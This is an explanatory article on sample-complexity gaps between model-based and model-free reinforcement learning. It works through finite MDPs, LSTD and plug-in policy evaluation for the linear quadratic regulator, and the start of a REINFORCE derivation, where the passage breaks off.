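# Polynomial and exponential gaps between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning: the linear quadratic regulator and beyond

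## Background: control, learning and sample complexity

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions over time in an environment whose behaviour the learner does not know in advance. Control theory studies much the same problem, traditionally for physical systems whose equations an engineer can roughly write down. In both fields, the learner uses a record of past actions and their results to find a rule for acting well, and the methods for doing this fall into two families. A model-based method estimates from the record how the environment behaves, then computes a good rule from that estimate. A model-free method learns how good each action is, or adjusts the rule directly, without estimating how the environment behaves.

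Researchers have argued for decades about whether model-based or model-free methods need less data. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and Allen-Zhu (2018) described the question of whether model-free methods can be sample-efficient as one of the most fundamental in the field, and considered it unsolved even for environments with finitely many states and actions. Proofs since then show that the gap between the two families grows exponentially in some problems, grows with the dimension of the system in others, and almost disappears in others still. No theorem ranks the families in general. Each result covers particular algorithms on a particular class of problems, and is stated in terms from Markov decision processes and linear control.

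### A machine that wears out

Suppose a factory machine is either good or worn, and each morning its operator either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 1, and the next morning the machine is still good with probability 0.8 and worn otherwise. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. A repair earns nothing, and the machine is good the next morning. The operator has three days.

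The machine's condition is the *state*, the operator's choice is the *action*, the earnings are the *reward*, and the number of days is the *horizon*, H. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, which makes this a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state or, when the horizon is fixed, for each state and day. Its *value function* gives the expected total reward from a state onward. Its *Q-function* gives the expected total reward from taking a given action in a state and following the policy afterwards.

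An operator who knows all the probabilities can work backwards from the last day. On day 3 it is best to run the machine in either condition, which earns 1 if it is good and 0.4 if it is worn. On day 2, running a worn machine is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and repairing it is worth 0 + 1 = 1, so the operator should repair it. A good machine on day 2 is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.88. On day 1, repairing a worn machine is therefore worth 1.88, while running it is worth only 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. This backward calculation is called dynamic programming, and each step applies the Bellman equation (value now equals reward now plus expected value next). Many problems have no last day, and these usually use a *discount factor* γ below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. The quantity 1/(1−γ) then acts as the horizon, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps.

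Now suppose the operator does not know that a run leaves a good machine worn with probability 0.2. A model-based method estimates this probability by counting. If 11 of 50 runs left a good machine worn, the estimate is 0.22, and the method repeats the backward calculation with 0.22 in place of 0.2. Fitting a model and then computing as if it were exact is called the *plug-in* approach, or *certainty equivalence* in control engineering.

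Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, does not estimate the probability. It keeps a table of Q-values, and after each day it moves one entry a small way towards the sum of that day's reward and the largest entry for the next state. Suppose the entry for repairing a worn machine on day 2 is 0.5, the largest entry for a good machine on day 3 is 1, and the step size is 0.1. After a successful repair, which earns no reward that day, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 0.55. *Policy gradient* methods, which are also model-free, run a partly random policy, record the reward, and adjust the policy's parameters to make the choices that preceded high rewards more likely.

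*Sample complexity* is the number of observed transitions or trajectories that a method needs to reach a stated accuracy. The exact measure varies. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, count the samples needed to guarantee, with high probability, an error below a threshold ε. An older convention, for learners that never stop, counts the time steps at which the current policy is worse than the best one by more than ε. Other work measures *regret*, the total reward lost during learning relative to the best policy. Access to data also varies. With a simulator, the learner can try any action in any state, but without one it must reach the relevant states through its own actions. Results are comparable only when they use the same measure and the same kind of access to data.

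### The linear quadratic regulator

Positions, temperatures and voltages do not come in a short list of states. For continuous quantities like these the standard test problem is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), which Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as the simplest non-trivial problem on which to compare learning methods. A method that fails on a simple problem, he argued, probably has a flaw that would also hurt it on a complicated one. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, set LQR beside the finite MDP as two instances of one general problem. The state evolves by

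xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

where the state x is a list of n numbers, the input u (the action) is a list of d numbers, A and B are fixed matrices, and w is random noise. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The designer chooses the matrices Q and R; Q penalises distance from the target state, zero, and R penalises effort. (The letter Q also names the Q-function, an unfortunate collision that the literature has never fixed.) The aim is the least expected cost. Over a long horizon, with A and B known, the best policy is a *linear controller*, u = Kx, for one fixed matrix K.

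Two classical equations do the work that backward calculation did for the machine. The *Lyapunov equation* evaluates a controller that someone has already chosen. Under u = Kx the state follows xₜ₊₁ = L xₜ + wₜ with L = A + BK, the *closed-loop* matrix. The future cost from state x is xᵀPx plus a constant, where P solves

P = LᵀPL + Q + KᵀRK.

This is the Bellman equation again, with Q + KᵀRK accounting for the current cost and LᵀPL for all costs from the next state on. Because noise keeps the system moving forever, the total cost would be infinite, so the definition of value subtracts the average cost per step. The noise then affects only the constant term in the value.

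With a single state variable, L is a number ℓ and the equation becomes P = ℓ²P + q, so

P = q/(1−ℓ²).

Here q is the cost of one step from x = 1, including control effort. A deviation of 1 shrinks to ℓ, then ℓ², so the step costs are q, qℓ², qℓ⁴ and so on, and the formula is the sum of this geometric series. For the system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ with cost x² + u², the controller K = −0.5 gives ℓ = 0.5 and q = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so P = 1.25/0.75, about 1.67. A weaker controller, K = −0.1, gives ℓ = 0.9 and q = 1.01, so P rises to 1.01/0.19, about 5.32.

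The same formula shows that estimating P gets harder as ℓ approaches 1. If a learner overestimates ℓ by 0.01 and plugs the estimate in, the computed P is too high by about 0.02 for the controller with ℓ = 0.5 and by about 0.56 for the one with ℓ = 0.9, some 25 times as much. Near ℓ = 1 the system is close to instability and 1−ℓ² is close to zero, which is why powers of 1/(1−ℓ²), or their matrix equivalents, often appear in error bounds for linear systems.

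The *Riccati equation* finds the best controller. Its solution P is the cost matrix of the optimal K, and K follows from it:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

In the one-variable system this reduces to P = 1 + P − P²/(1+P), or P² = P + 1. P is therefore the golden ratio, about 1.618, with K about −0.618 and ℓ about 0.382. Putting this K back into the Lyapunov formula gives 1.382/(1−0.146), which is again 1.618. The cruder controller K = −0.5 has a P only 3 per cent higher. The cost is flat near the optimum, so a small error in K raises it only slightly.

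A learner that doesn't know A and B can use the plug-in method for LQR, which estimates them by *least squares* and then uses the estimates to solve whichever of the two equations is needed. Least squares chooses the matrices that best predict each recorded next state from the state and input before it. A model-free learner can estimate P from the observed states and costs, for example by *least-squares temporal difference learning* (LSTD), which finds the quadratic function that best fits the Bellman equation along the recorded trajectory. Alternatively, it can improve K directly by policy gradient. Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the plug-in method with these two model-free algorithms.

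### Defining "model-free" by memory

A theorem about all model-free methods needs a general definition of "model-free", which is harder to give than an agreed example such as Q-learning. Strehl and Li (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began with the usual intuition that model-based algorithms keep information about transitions and model-free ones keep only a value function. Instead of formalising this intuition, they defined an algorithm as model-free if its memory use is always o(S²A), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. They called this definition crisp "if somewhat unintuitive". It means that memory grows strictly more slowly than S²A, the number of transition probabilities in the environment. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full model takes 10 million numbers and a Q-table takes 10,000. Theorists working on finite problems, including Chen and colleagues,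 still use this convention.

The convention does not distinguish model-based from model-free methods in LQR. The states are continuous, so S is infinite and we have to count matrix entries instead. As Tu and Recht point out, the model (A and B together) takes about n(n+d) numbers. The Q-function of a linear system is quadratic in the state and input together, so it takes about (n+d)². For n = 100 and d = 10, the model takes 11,000 numbers and the Q-function takes 12,100, or 6,105 if the program exploits the symmetry of the matrix. When there are no more inputs than state variables, (n+d)² is at most twice n(n+d), so smaller storage cannot explain any advantage one family has over the other in LQR.

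Memory is also a doubtful criterion in practice. Many model-free methods for robots keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they reuse to update the value function. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated running robot whose buffer holds 100,000 transitions. They note that one can interpret such a buffer as an implicit model of the dynamics, and that the distinction between model-based and model-free methods is "not always sharp". Recht cautions that choosing a form for the Q-function is itself a modelling assumption, so "model-free" nearly always means only that the method has no model of the state transitions.

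For linear systems we have to use the informal definition, under which a method is model-free if it never estimates the dynamics. For large problems outside linear control, *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the memory criterion with one based on what information about a state the algorithm may use.

### Kinds of bound

An *upper bound* on sample complexity guarantees that an algorithm needs at most a given number of samples on any problem in the class. The algorithm may need far fewer samples than the bound, so comparing the best upper bounds for model-based and model-free methods does not show which family needs fewer.

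A case from finite MDPs shows how badly it can fail. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, gave upper bounds for the model-based algorithm R-MAX and the model-free algorithm Delayed Q-learning. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they are

R-MAX: S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶)

Delayed Q-learning: SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)

With 1,000 states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the expressions for R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning are equal. If γ rises to 0.99, the R-MAX bound is 100 times smaller. If γ stays at 0.9 and the number of states rises to 100,000, the Delayed Q-learning bound is 100 times smaller. Strehl and colleagues called the bounds incomparable and warned that both might be pessimistic. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a bound of SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁷) for a refined variant of Q-learning. At 1,000 states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10,000 times smaller than the bound for Delayed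 Q-learning and 100 times smaller than the one for R-MAX. The new bound therefore reversed the ranking of the two families by upper bound at those settings, although the environments had not changed.

For LQR, Recht reports an error of order √((n+d)/T) for a model-based controller after a trajectory of T steps, and one of order √(n²/T) for LSTD. He finds the contrast suggestive but says that comparing worst-case upper bounds is "certainly not valid". The two errors are also different quantities, since the first is the relative excess cost of a controller and the second is the error in a value function.

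Proving a separation requires a *lower bound* showing that the worse approach cannot do better than some amount, and an upper bound below that amount for the better approach on the same problems. The meaning of the separation depends on how many algorithms the lower bound covers.

An *algorithm-specific* lower bound covers one named algorithm. Tu and Recht proved such bounds for LSTD and for policy gradient. These bounds can be very sharp, because the algorithm's error can be calculated exactly, but they leave open whether some other model-free algorithm would do as well as the model-based one. A *family-wide* lower bound covers every algorithm that satisfies a stated definition, including ones not yet invented. Sun and colleagues proved one that grows as 2^H for their definition of model-free. The significance of a family-wide bound depends on whether the definition includes the methods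 people care about, and whether it rules out anything those methods would normally have.

A *minimax* lower bound limits how well any algorithm can do on the worst problem in a given set. Strehl and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs on the order of (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ) samples on some finite MDP, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Such a bound applies equally to model-based and model-free methods, so it cannot separate them on its own, but it can show that a method is already about as good as possible. For instance, the guarantee for Delayed Q-learning matches this bound in its dependence on S, so no method can improve on that dependence in the worst case.

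The size of a separation matters as much as its scope. A *polynomial gap* is a ratio of sample complexities that grows as a power of some quantity, and an *exponential gap* is one that grows as a constant raised to that quantity. Suppose a model-based method needs 1,000 trajectories and a model-free method needs n times as many, where n is the dimension of the system. At n = 100 the model-free method needs 100,000 trajectories, which are hard to collect on a physical robot but often feasible in simulation. If it instead needs 2^H trajectories, where H is the horizon, it needs 1,024 at H = 10, about a million at H = 20, and about 10^15 at H = 50. A simulator producing 1,000 trajectories a second would take about 36,000 years to generate 10^15. Adding one step to the horizon doubles a gap of 2^H, while doubling a gap of n requires doubling the dimension.

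### Two opposed intuitions

Before any of these proofs, there were plausible arguments for expecting either family to win.

The argument for model-free methods is that a value function or a policy may be simpler than the environment. A driver does not have to predict how the leaves on roadside trees will move, so data used to learn this would be wasted. Recht attributes to many researchers the view that finding a policy for one task is often easier than fitting a general model of the dynamics, and Sun and colleagues note that models usually have more free parameters. A finite MDP, for example, has S²A transition probabilities but only SA Q-values. In 2006, Strehl and Li settled an open question by proving that acting well in an unknown finite MDP does not require learning the whole model. The sample complexity of their model-free algorithm grows only as SA, whereas the best previous guarantees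 grew as S²A, which is about the number of samples needed to learn the whole model.

Model-based methods can also be biased, because more data will not remove the error if the true dynamics lie outside the class of models that the learner searches. Tu and Recht describe a rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more samples but tend to perform better in the end, because they avoid errors from a wrong model. Most of the theorems exclude this bias by assuming *realizability*, meaning that the true model or value function lies in the class the learner searches. Sun and colleagues stress that this assumption is stronger for a model than for a value function.

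The argument for model-based methods is that they use more of the information in each observation. After each transition, a model-based learner compares its prediction with the entire next state. A learner that fits a value function checks only one number, comparing the current state's value with the cost plus the next state's value. Recht notes that if the state has n dimensions, each time step gives n equations for fitting the model but only one for fitting the value function.

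For a fixed linear controller with n = 100, the closed-loop matrix L has 10,000 unknown entries. Each step supplies 100 equations, so without noise about 100 steps could determine L. The value matrix P has only 5,050 distinct entries, but each step supplies just one equation for them, so learning P directly takes about 5,050 steps, some 50 times as many. With noise, both methods need more steps, and counting equations is not enough to work out how many more.

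## Evaluating a linear controller

The simplest task for comparing the two families is *policy evaluation*, in which the controller K is already chosen and the learner estimates its cost. Tu and Recht made this the first of their two comparisons; the second, with policy gradient, concerns choosing K. The system runs once for T steps under u = Kx, with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every coordinate of the state. The controller is *stabilising*, meaning that deviations decay to zero under the closed-loop matrix L = A + BK. The learner uses this run to estimate the matrix P in the future cost xᵀPx. Its error is the sum of the squared errors in all n² entries of P, averaged over possible runs.

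Because the input is always exactly Kx, the data do not determine A and B separately. Increasing A slightly and decreasing BK by the same amount would leave the data unchanged. This does not affect the evaluation of K, since the Lyapunov equation depends on A and B only through L, but it would matter to a learner looking for a better K.

For both algorithms, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/T, so Tu and Recht compare the limit of T × error as T grows. If the limit is 1,000 for one algorithm and 8,000 for the other, the second needs a trajectory eight times as long to reach the same accuracy. This holds only when both trajectories are long enough for T × error to be close to its limit, and the theorems do not establish how long that is.

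### The two algorithms

The plug-in method has two steps. It first estimates L by least squares:

L̂ = (Σ xₜ₊₁xₜᵀ)(Σ xₜxₜᵀ)⁻¹

This amounts to n separate regressions, one for each coordinate of the next state, with n unknown coefficients in each. The method then substitutes L̂ for L in the Lyapunov equation and solves for P̂. If L̂ is unstable, the equation may have no meaningful solution, and Tu and Recht's version returns zero. This safeguard simplifies the proof and makes no difference in the limit.

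LSTD relies on the fact that xᵀPx, though quadratic in the state, is linear in the entries of P. With two state variables,

xᵀPx = P₁₁x₁² + 2P₁₂x₁x₂ + P₂₂x₂²

The learner collects the products of state variables into a list of *features* φ(x), which has n(n+1)/2 members, and the matching entries of P into a list p, scaled so that φ(x)ᵀp = xᵀPx. Tu and Recht's earlier paper, *Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017), sets out the general recipe: once the value function is linear in known features, the Bellman equation becomes a system of linear equations. Here it reads

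φ(xₜ)ᵀp = cₜ − λ + E[φ(xₜ₊₁)]ᵀp

where cₜ is the cost at step t, λ is the average cost per step and E denotes the expected value given xₜ.

The learner cannot compute that expectation without a model, so it substitutes the features of the next state that actually occurred. Each step then supplies one noisy equation, (φₜ − φₜ₊₁)ᵀp ≈ cₜ − λ. Ordinary least squares on these equations would give a biased answer however long the run, because the noise enters φₜ₊₁, which least squares would treat as exact. LSTD avoids the bias by multiplying each equation by φₜ, which is fixed before the noise arrives, and adding up over the whole run:

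[Σ φₜ(φₜ − φₜ₊₁)ᵀ] p̂ = Σ φₜ(cₜ − λ)

Solving this system of n(n+1)/2 equations in as many unknowns gives P̂. The algorithm never computes A, B or L, so it is model-free in the informal sense. Matni and colleagues describe a variant, LSTD-Q, whose features also include the inputs. It estimates the Q-function and can evaluate one controller with data gathered under another.

The two algorithms receive slightly different information. The plug-in method uses the cost matrices Q and R, while LSTD uses only the observed costs. This hardly matters over a long run, because the costs are exact quadratic functions of the state, and n(n+1)/2 suitable observations are enough to recover Q + KᵀRK. Tu and Recht also give LSTD the true average cost λ, which it would have to estimate in practice. They argue that this can only reduce its error.

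### Tu and Recht's three theorems

Theorem 2.1 gives an upper bound on T × error for the plug-in method. Theorem 2.2 gives a lower bound for LSTD, which is the plug-in method's error plus a nonnegative term. In the limit, therefore, LSTD does not beat the plug-in method on any stable linear system.

Both bounds are matrix expressions that depend on the system. To see how large they are, Tu and Recht consider a family in which L multiplies the state by one factor within some subspace and by a smaller factor in all other directions, with neither factor above a number ρ < 1. They take Q + KᵀRK to be the identity matrix and let the subspace fill a fixed share of the n dimensions. Leaving out constants, T × error is then

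plug-in: at most ρ²n²/(1−ρ²)³

LSTD: at least ρ²n³/(1−ρ²)³

The two expressions differ by a factor of n, the state dimension. Both depend on ρ in the same way, so by this measure a system near instability is equally hard for both methods. The n³ is also a fair description of LSTD, since Matni and colleagues report that LSTD can estimate the value function to within ε with on the order of n³/ε² samples.

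Theorem 2.3 is a minimax lower bound. For any estimator that uses a trajectory of T steps, the error is at least of order ρ²n²/((1−ρ²)³T) for some member of the family, if n exceeds a fixed constant and T is at least of order n(1−ρ²)/ρ². The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space contains on the order of e^(cn²) subspaces that are all far apart, where c is a positive constant. Each subspace defines a system in which L is slightly larger within that subspace than outside it. This difference can be small enough that no method can reliably tell which system produced a trajectory, while the systems' matrices P still differ enough to cause the stated error. The plug-in method matches this bound up to a constant factor.

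The proofs of the first two theorems use classical large-sample statistics. A version of the *central limit theorem* for Markov chains shows that the error in L̂ is approximately Gaussian after a long run, with an explicit covariance. The *delta method* then gives the approximate distribution of the error in P̂, because when the error in L̂ is small, the error in P̂ is approximately the derivative of P with respect to L, multiplied by the error in L̂.

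With one state variable the calculation is short. The estimate of ℓ has variance (1−ℓ²)/T, and the derivative of P = q/(1−ℓ²) is 2qℓ/(1−ℓ²)². Squaring the derivative and multiplying by the variance gives

T × error = 4ℓ²q²/(1−ℓ²)³

The derivative contributes four powers of 1/(1−ℓ²), and the variance cancels one of them. This is because a system that settles slowly moves further from zero, so ℓ can be estimated more precisely.

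The central limit theorem applies directly to the sums in LSTD's linear system. Even if the typical error behaves as the Gaussian approximation predicts, rare, very large errors could raise the average. Tu and Recht have to rule this out for the plug-in method, where they want an upper bound, but not for LSTD, where they want a lower bound and such errors could only push the average further above it.

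### An exact calculation

Suppose L = ρI and Q + KᵀRK = qI, where I is the identity matrix. The system is then n separate copies of the one-variable system, although neither algorithm uses this fact. The true P is q/(1−ρ²) × I, and we can calculate both errors exactly in the limit.

For the plug-in method, the errors in the n² entries of L̂ are independent, each with variance (1−ρ²)/T. If X is the matrix of these errors, P̂ is off by ρq/(1−ρ²)² × (X + Xᵀ). Each of the n diagonal entries of X + Xᵀ is twice an entry of X, which gives 4 units of variance. Each of the n(n−1) others is a sum of two independent entries, which gives 2 units. The total is 4n + 2n(n−1) = 2n(n+1) units, so

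T × error (plug-in) = 2n(n+1)ρ²q²/(1−ρ²)³

For LSTD, the noise in one step's equation is the difference between the value of the next state and its expectation:

q/(1−ρ²) × [2ρ xₜᵀwₜ + |wₜ|² − nσ²]

Given xₜ, the part in brackets has variance 4ρ²σ²|xₜ|² + 2nσ⁴. LSTD multiplies this noise by φₜ, whose squared length is |xₜ|⁴. It then divides by a matrix that approaches T × 2s²(1−ρ²) times the identity, where s = σ²/(1−ρ²) is the long-run variance of each coordinate of the state. The remaining ingredients are the Gaussian averages of |x|⁴ and |x|⁶, which are n(n+2)s² and n(n+2)(n+4)s³. Putting these together, σ² cancels and

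T × error (LSTD) = n(n+2)(n+4)ρ²q²/(1−ρ²)³ + n²(n+2)q²/(2(1−ρ²)²)

Dividing this by the plug-in error gives the ratio of the trajectory lengths that the two methods need:

(n+2)/(2(n+1)) × [n + 4 + n(1−ρ²)/(2ρ²)]

The table is for ρ = 0.9. Its middle columns give the number of steps needed, according to the limiting formulas, for a typical error of 10 per cent of the size of P.

| State dimension n | Plug-in steps | LSTD steps | Ratio |
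|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 6,500 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 9,400 | 78,000 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 86,000 | 5.0 million | 58 |

The ratio also depends on ρ. For n = 10, it is 8.3 at ρ = 0.9, about 16 at ρ = 0.5 and about 280 at ρ = 0.1. When ρ is small, P barely changes with L, so errors in L̂ have little effect, but the term |wₜ|² still adds error to LSTD. Both methods are fairly accurate when ρ is small, so a large ratio matters less there than near instability.

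This calculation also reveals a mistake in the preprint of Tu and Recht's paper. With one state variable, the lower bound printed in Theorem 2.2 is 24ρ²q²/(1−ρ²)³. At ρ = 0.9 and q = 1 that is about 2,830, which cannot be a lower bound because the exact error of LSTD is only about 1,810. The last line of the derivation of LSTD's matrix drops a factor of 2, and because the matrix enters the bound squared, the printed bound is four times too large. The corrected bound is about 710. It is still the plug-in error plus a nonnegative term, and it still grows as n³, so the mistake affects only the constants.

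### Why LSTD needs more data

If the state has 100 coordinates and L = ρI, a large noise term in coordinate 37 at one step affects the plug-in method only through the regression for that coordinate. It changes only row 37 of L̂ and, to a first approximation, only row 37 and column 37 of P̂. LSTD has a single equation for that step, which combines the noise from all 100 coordinates, and this combined noise affects the estimate of every entry of P.

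The extra factor of n comes from the noise in LSTD's equations. All n coordinates contribute to the noise in each equation, so its variance grows in proportion to n. In the plug-in method, the noise in each regression comes from one coordinate and does not grow with n. The number of unknowns does not explain the gap, since LSTD has about n²/2 and the plug-in method has n².

At n = 1, the ratio of 3.8 comes from how the algorithms weight the data, since there is only one coordinate and nothing to mix. The plug-in method's error is proportional to the sum of xₜwₜ over the run, and LSTD's is mostly proportional to the sum of xₜ³wₜ. The cube gives too much weight to a few steps with large deviations. This weighting alone accounts for a ratio of 15/4, or 3.75, and the term in |wₜ|² accounts for the rest.

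The earlier estimate of a ratio of about 50 for n = 100 relied on Recht's explanation that LSTD reduces each new state to a single number, and the exact ratio does approach 52.5 as ρ approaches 1. But Cheikhi and Russo (2024), in *On the Limited Representational Power of Value Functions*, found a case where this explanation fails. They kept the linear dynamics but made the reward linear in the state instead of quadratic, which makes the value function linear too. LSTD still receives one number per step, but its estimate is identical to the plug-in estimate on every data set because the two formulas simplify to the same expression.

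They then restricted the dynamics to be diagonal, so that no coordinate of the state influences another. A plug-in method that uses this restriction estimates n numbers instead of n², which reduces its error accordingly. LSTD does not benefit, because the value function can still be any linear function of the state. The restriction therefore does not narrow the set of value functions LSTD searches, and its estimate stays the same. By their formulas, with a discount factor of 0.9, every diagonal entry equal to 0.9 and n = 40, LSTD's error is about 38 times that of the diagonal plug-in method. The ordinary plug-in method, which ignores the restriction, has the same error as LSTD.

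The earlier estimate also divided the number of unknowns by the number of equations per step. The table extends that calculation to the other problems.

| Problem | Steps to fit the model | Steps to fit the value function | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear dynamics, quadratic cost (LQR) | n²/n = n | n(n+1)/2 | (n+1)/2 |
| Linear dynamics, linear cost | n²/n = n | n | 1 |
| Diagonal dynamics, linear cost | n/n = 1 | n | n |
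| Finite problem with S states | S²/S = S | S | 1 |

The calculation misses constant factors such as the 3.8 at n = 1, but it gives the right growth with n in the first three rows. In the last row the two methods again agree exactly.

### LSTD as a fitted model

A finite problem fits LSTD's framework if each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The value function is then simply a table. Consider again the machine that wears out, under the policy of running it when good and repairing it when worn, with discount factor 0.9. Suppose that a good machine ran 50 times and was worn the next morning on 11 of them. For the good state, LSTD's equation is

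50 V(good) − 0.9 × [39 V(good) + 11 V(worn)] = 50

Dividing by 50 gives

V(good) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.78 V(good) + 0.22 V(worn)]

This is the Bellman equation with the transition probabilities estimated by counting. The equation for the worn state works in the same way, and both methods arrive at V(good) = 8.35, against a true value of 8.47. LSTD is therefore the plug-in method in disguise, and there can be no gap between them in a finite problem with a full table. (Q-learning is a different algorithm.)

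The equivalence extends to any features. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (2012) proves that LSTD gives the same answer as a model fitted by least squares to predict the next features and the reward from the current features. With one feature per state, that model is the table of estimated transition probabilities. With quadratic features, it is a linear rule that predicts the products of state variables at the next step from those at the current step.

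Let Z be the list of all n² products xᵢxⱼ. For a linear system, the correct rule of this kind is that the expected next list is MZ plus a constant. Here M is the *Kronecker product* of L with itself, an n² × n² matrix in which every entry is the product of two entries of L. For n = 100, M has 100 million entries, all determined by the 10,000 entries of L. Cheikhi and Russo showed that, for discounted costs, LSTD is equivalent to a plug-in method that estimates M by least squares without requiring it to be a Kronecker product. LSTD therefore fits a model with on the order of n⁴ free numbers when n² would be enough.

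They attribute the gap to a loss of information. If a system is linear, its value function is quadratic, but many other models also have quadratic value functions. An algorithm given only the set of possible value functions and the data therefore cannot use the knowledge that the system is linear. This explains why the gap grows with n, but not why there is a gap at n = 1, where M is the single number ℓ² and the constraint does not reduce the number of free parameters.

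On this account, the plug-in method's advantage in LQR comes from a correct assumption about the dynamics, and it can become a disadvantage if that assumption is wrong. One example is a one-variable system with cost x², in which each step multiplies the state by a random factor with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3 and then adds noise. The expected square of the next state is (0.64 + 0.09)x² plus a constant, so the value function is still quadratic, with P = 1/(1 − 0.73), about 3.70. The plug-in method estimates the average factor, 0.8, and computes 1/(1 − 0.64), about 2.78. More data will not correct this error, because the model treats the factor as constant. LSTD makes no assumption about how the square of the next state arises, and it converges to 3.70 when given the true average cost.

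Tu and Recht left more general lower bounds for model-free methods on LQR to future work. Cheikhi and Russo note that a value-based method designed around a particular known structure could recover the lost efficiency, but they leave open whether all generic value-based methods must lose efficiency as LSTD does. The definition of "model-free" by Sun and colleagues does not help, because it restricts the algorithm to the values that candidate value functions take at each state. Cheikhi and Russo point out that in problems like LQR an algorithm could recover the data from enough of these values, so the restriction rules out almost nothing.

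## Learning a linear controller

The other half of Tu and Recht's comparison concerns finding a good K instead of evaluating a given one. The learner runs N trajectories of T steps each, all starting from the zero state. Before each trajectory it chooses a matrix K, and during the trajectory it applies the input uₜ = Kxₜ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is random noise that the learner adds. Without this noise, the learner could not distinguish A from B using data from a single fixed K, as in policy evaluation. After N trajectories the learner returns a final controller K̂.

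The error is the *excess cost*, which is the expected total cost of running K̂ for T steps without added noise, minus the lowest cost any controller could achieve. Tu and Recht keep T fixed and let N grow, so the limit of N × excess cost replaces T × error. If the limit is 50, the excess cost is about 50/N for large N.

### A state that the input can cancel

Tu and Recht restrict the problem in two ways. The cost does not depend on the inputs, so the total cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states. And for every state x there is an input u with Ax + Bu = 0, so some input can always cancel the dynamics exactly. The best controller, K* = −B⁺A, where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, applies that input at every step. This makes the closed-loop matrix A + BK* zero, so each new state consists only of the latest noise. Tu and Recht also assume that A is stable, which makes K = 0 a safe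 starting point.

These restrictions are meant to guarantee that the version of policy gradient studied, which searches for one fixed K, converges to the optimum. In the general problem, the best K changes from step to step because a deviation near the end has less time to cause further costs. A search for one fixed K therefore could not reach the optimum. When the input can cancel the state, the same K is best at every step.

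The restrictions also give the cost a convenient shape. With one state variable and closed-loop factor ℓ = b(K − K*), the expected cost is

J(K) = σ_w² [T + (T−1)ℓ² + (T−2)ℓ⁴ + … + ℓ^(2(T−1))]

where σ_w² is the variance of the system's own noise. Every term after the first grows as K moves away from K*. With several variables J is not convex, but Tu and Recht prove that its slope along the line from K* to K is always positive and at least proportional to the distance. Gradient descent therefore has no other stationary point where it could get stuck.

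Their main comparison uses an even simpler family of systems:

A = ρUUᵀ,  B = ρU

Here U is an n × d matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, and ρ is between 0 and 1. With n = 10 and d = 5, there are five directions in which the input can push the state and deviations partly persist. In the other five, the state is just new noise at each step. The learner is not told which directions are which. The best controller is u = −Uᵀx, so learning to control the system amounts to learning U.

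### Fitting a model

The model-based algorithm uses K = 0 for all N trajectories, so its inputs are pure noise. It fits A and B together by least squares, puts the estimates into the Riccati equation with R = 0 and returns the resulting K̂. (Like the plug-in method for policy evaluation, it returns zero if the estimates fall outside certain limits.)

Tu and Recht use the infinite-horizon Riccati equation even though the task has a finite horizon. The estimated system will not satisfy the cancellation condition exactly, so its best controller over T steps would vary with time, and finding the best fixed controller is intractable in general. The finite- and infinite-horizon problems have the same solution for the true system, so the substitution adds no error in the limit as the estimate converges to that system.

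In the one-variable case the algorithm returns K̂ = −â/b̂. If a = b = 0.5, then K* = −1. With the estimates â = 0.52 and b̂ = 0.49, K̂ is about −1.06 and the true closed-loop factor is 0.5 − 0.53 = −0.03 instead of zero. The cost depends on the square of this factor, so it rises by only about 0.001σ_w² per step.

With more variables, the excess cost near the optimum is

(T−1) σ_w² × (sum of squared entries of B(K̂ − K*))

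If the errors in the two estimated matrices are ΔA and ΔB, the error in K̂ is approximately −B⁺(ΔA + ΔB K*), a matrix with nd entries. The squared error in each estimate shrinks as 1/(NT), because every step of every trajectory contributes to the regression. The cost of a wrong controller accumulates over T steps, so the two factors of T cancel, leaving an excess cost of order nd/N.

Theorem 2.4 bounds the limit of N × excess cost by a constant times d(Tr(P∞⁻¹) + ‖K*‖²), where P∞ is the long-run covariance of the state under random inputs and ‖K*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of K*. For the family above, this bound is of order nd.

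The model has n(n+d) unknown numbers, which is 150 for n = 10 and d = 5, while the controller has only 50. The extra unknowns do little harm, because to a first approximation only 50 combinations of the 150 errors affect K̂. This weakens, here, one argument for model-free methods, that learning a model wastes data on details that do not matter for control.

### The REINFORCE estimator

The model-free algorithm is *REINFORCE*, the basic policy gradient method. It needs the gradient of the expected cost with respect to K, which seems to require knowing how K affects later states. Matni and colleagues give the derivation that avoids this requirement.

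Let C(τ) be the total cost of a trajectory τ and p(τ) its probability density. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the expected cost is

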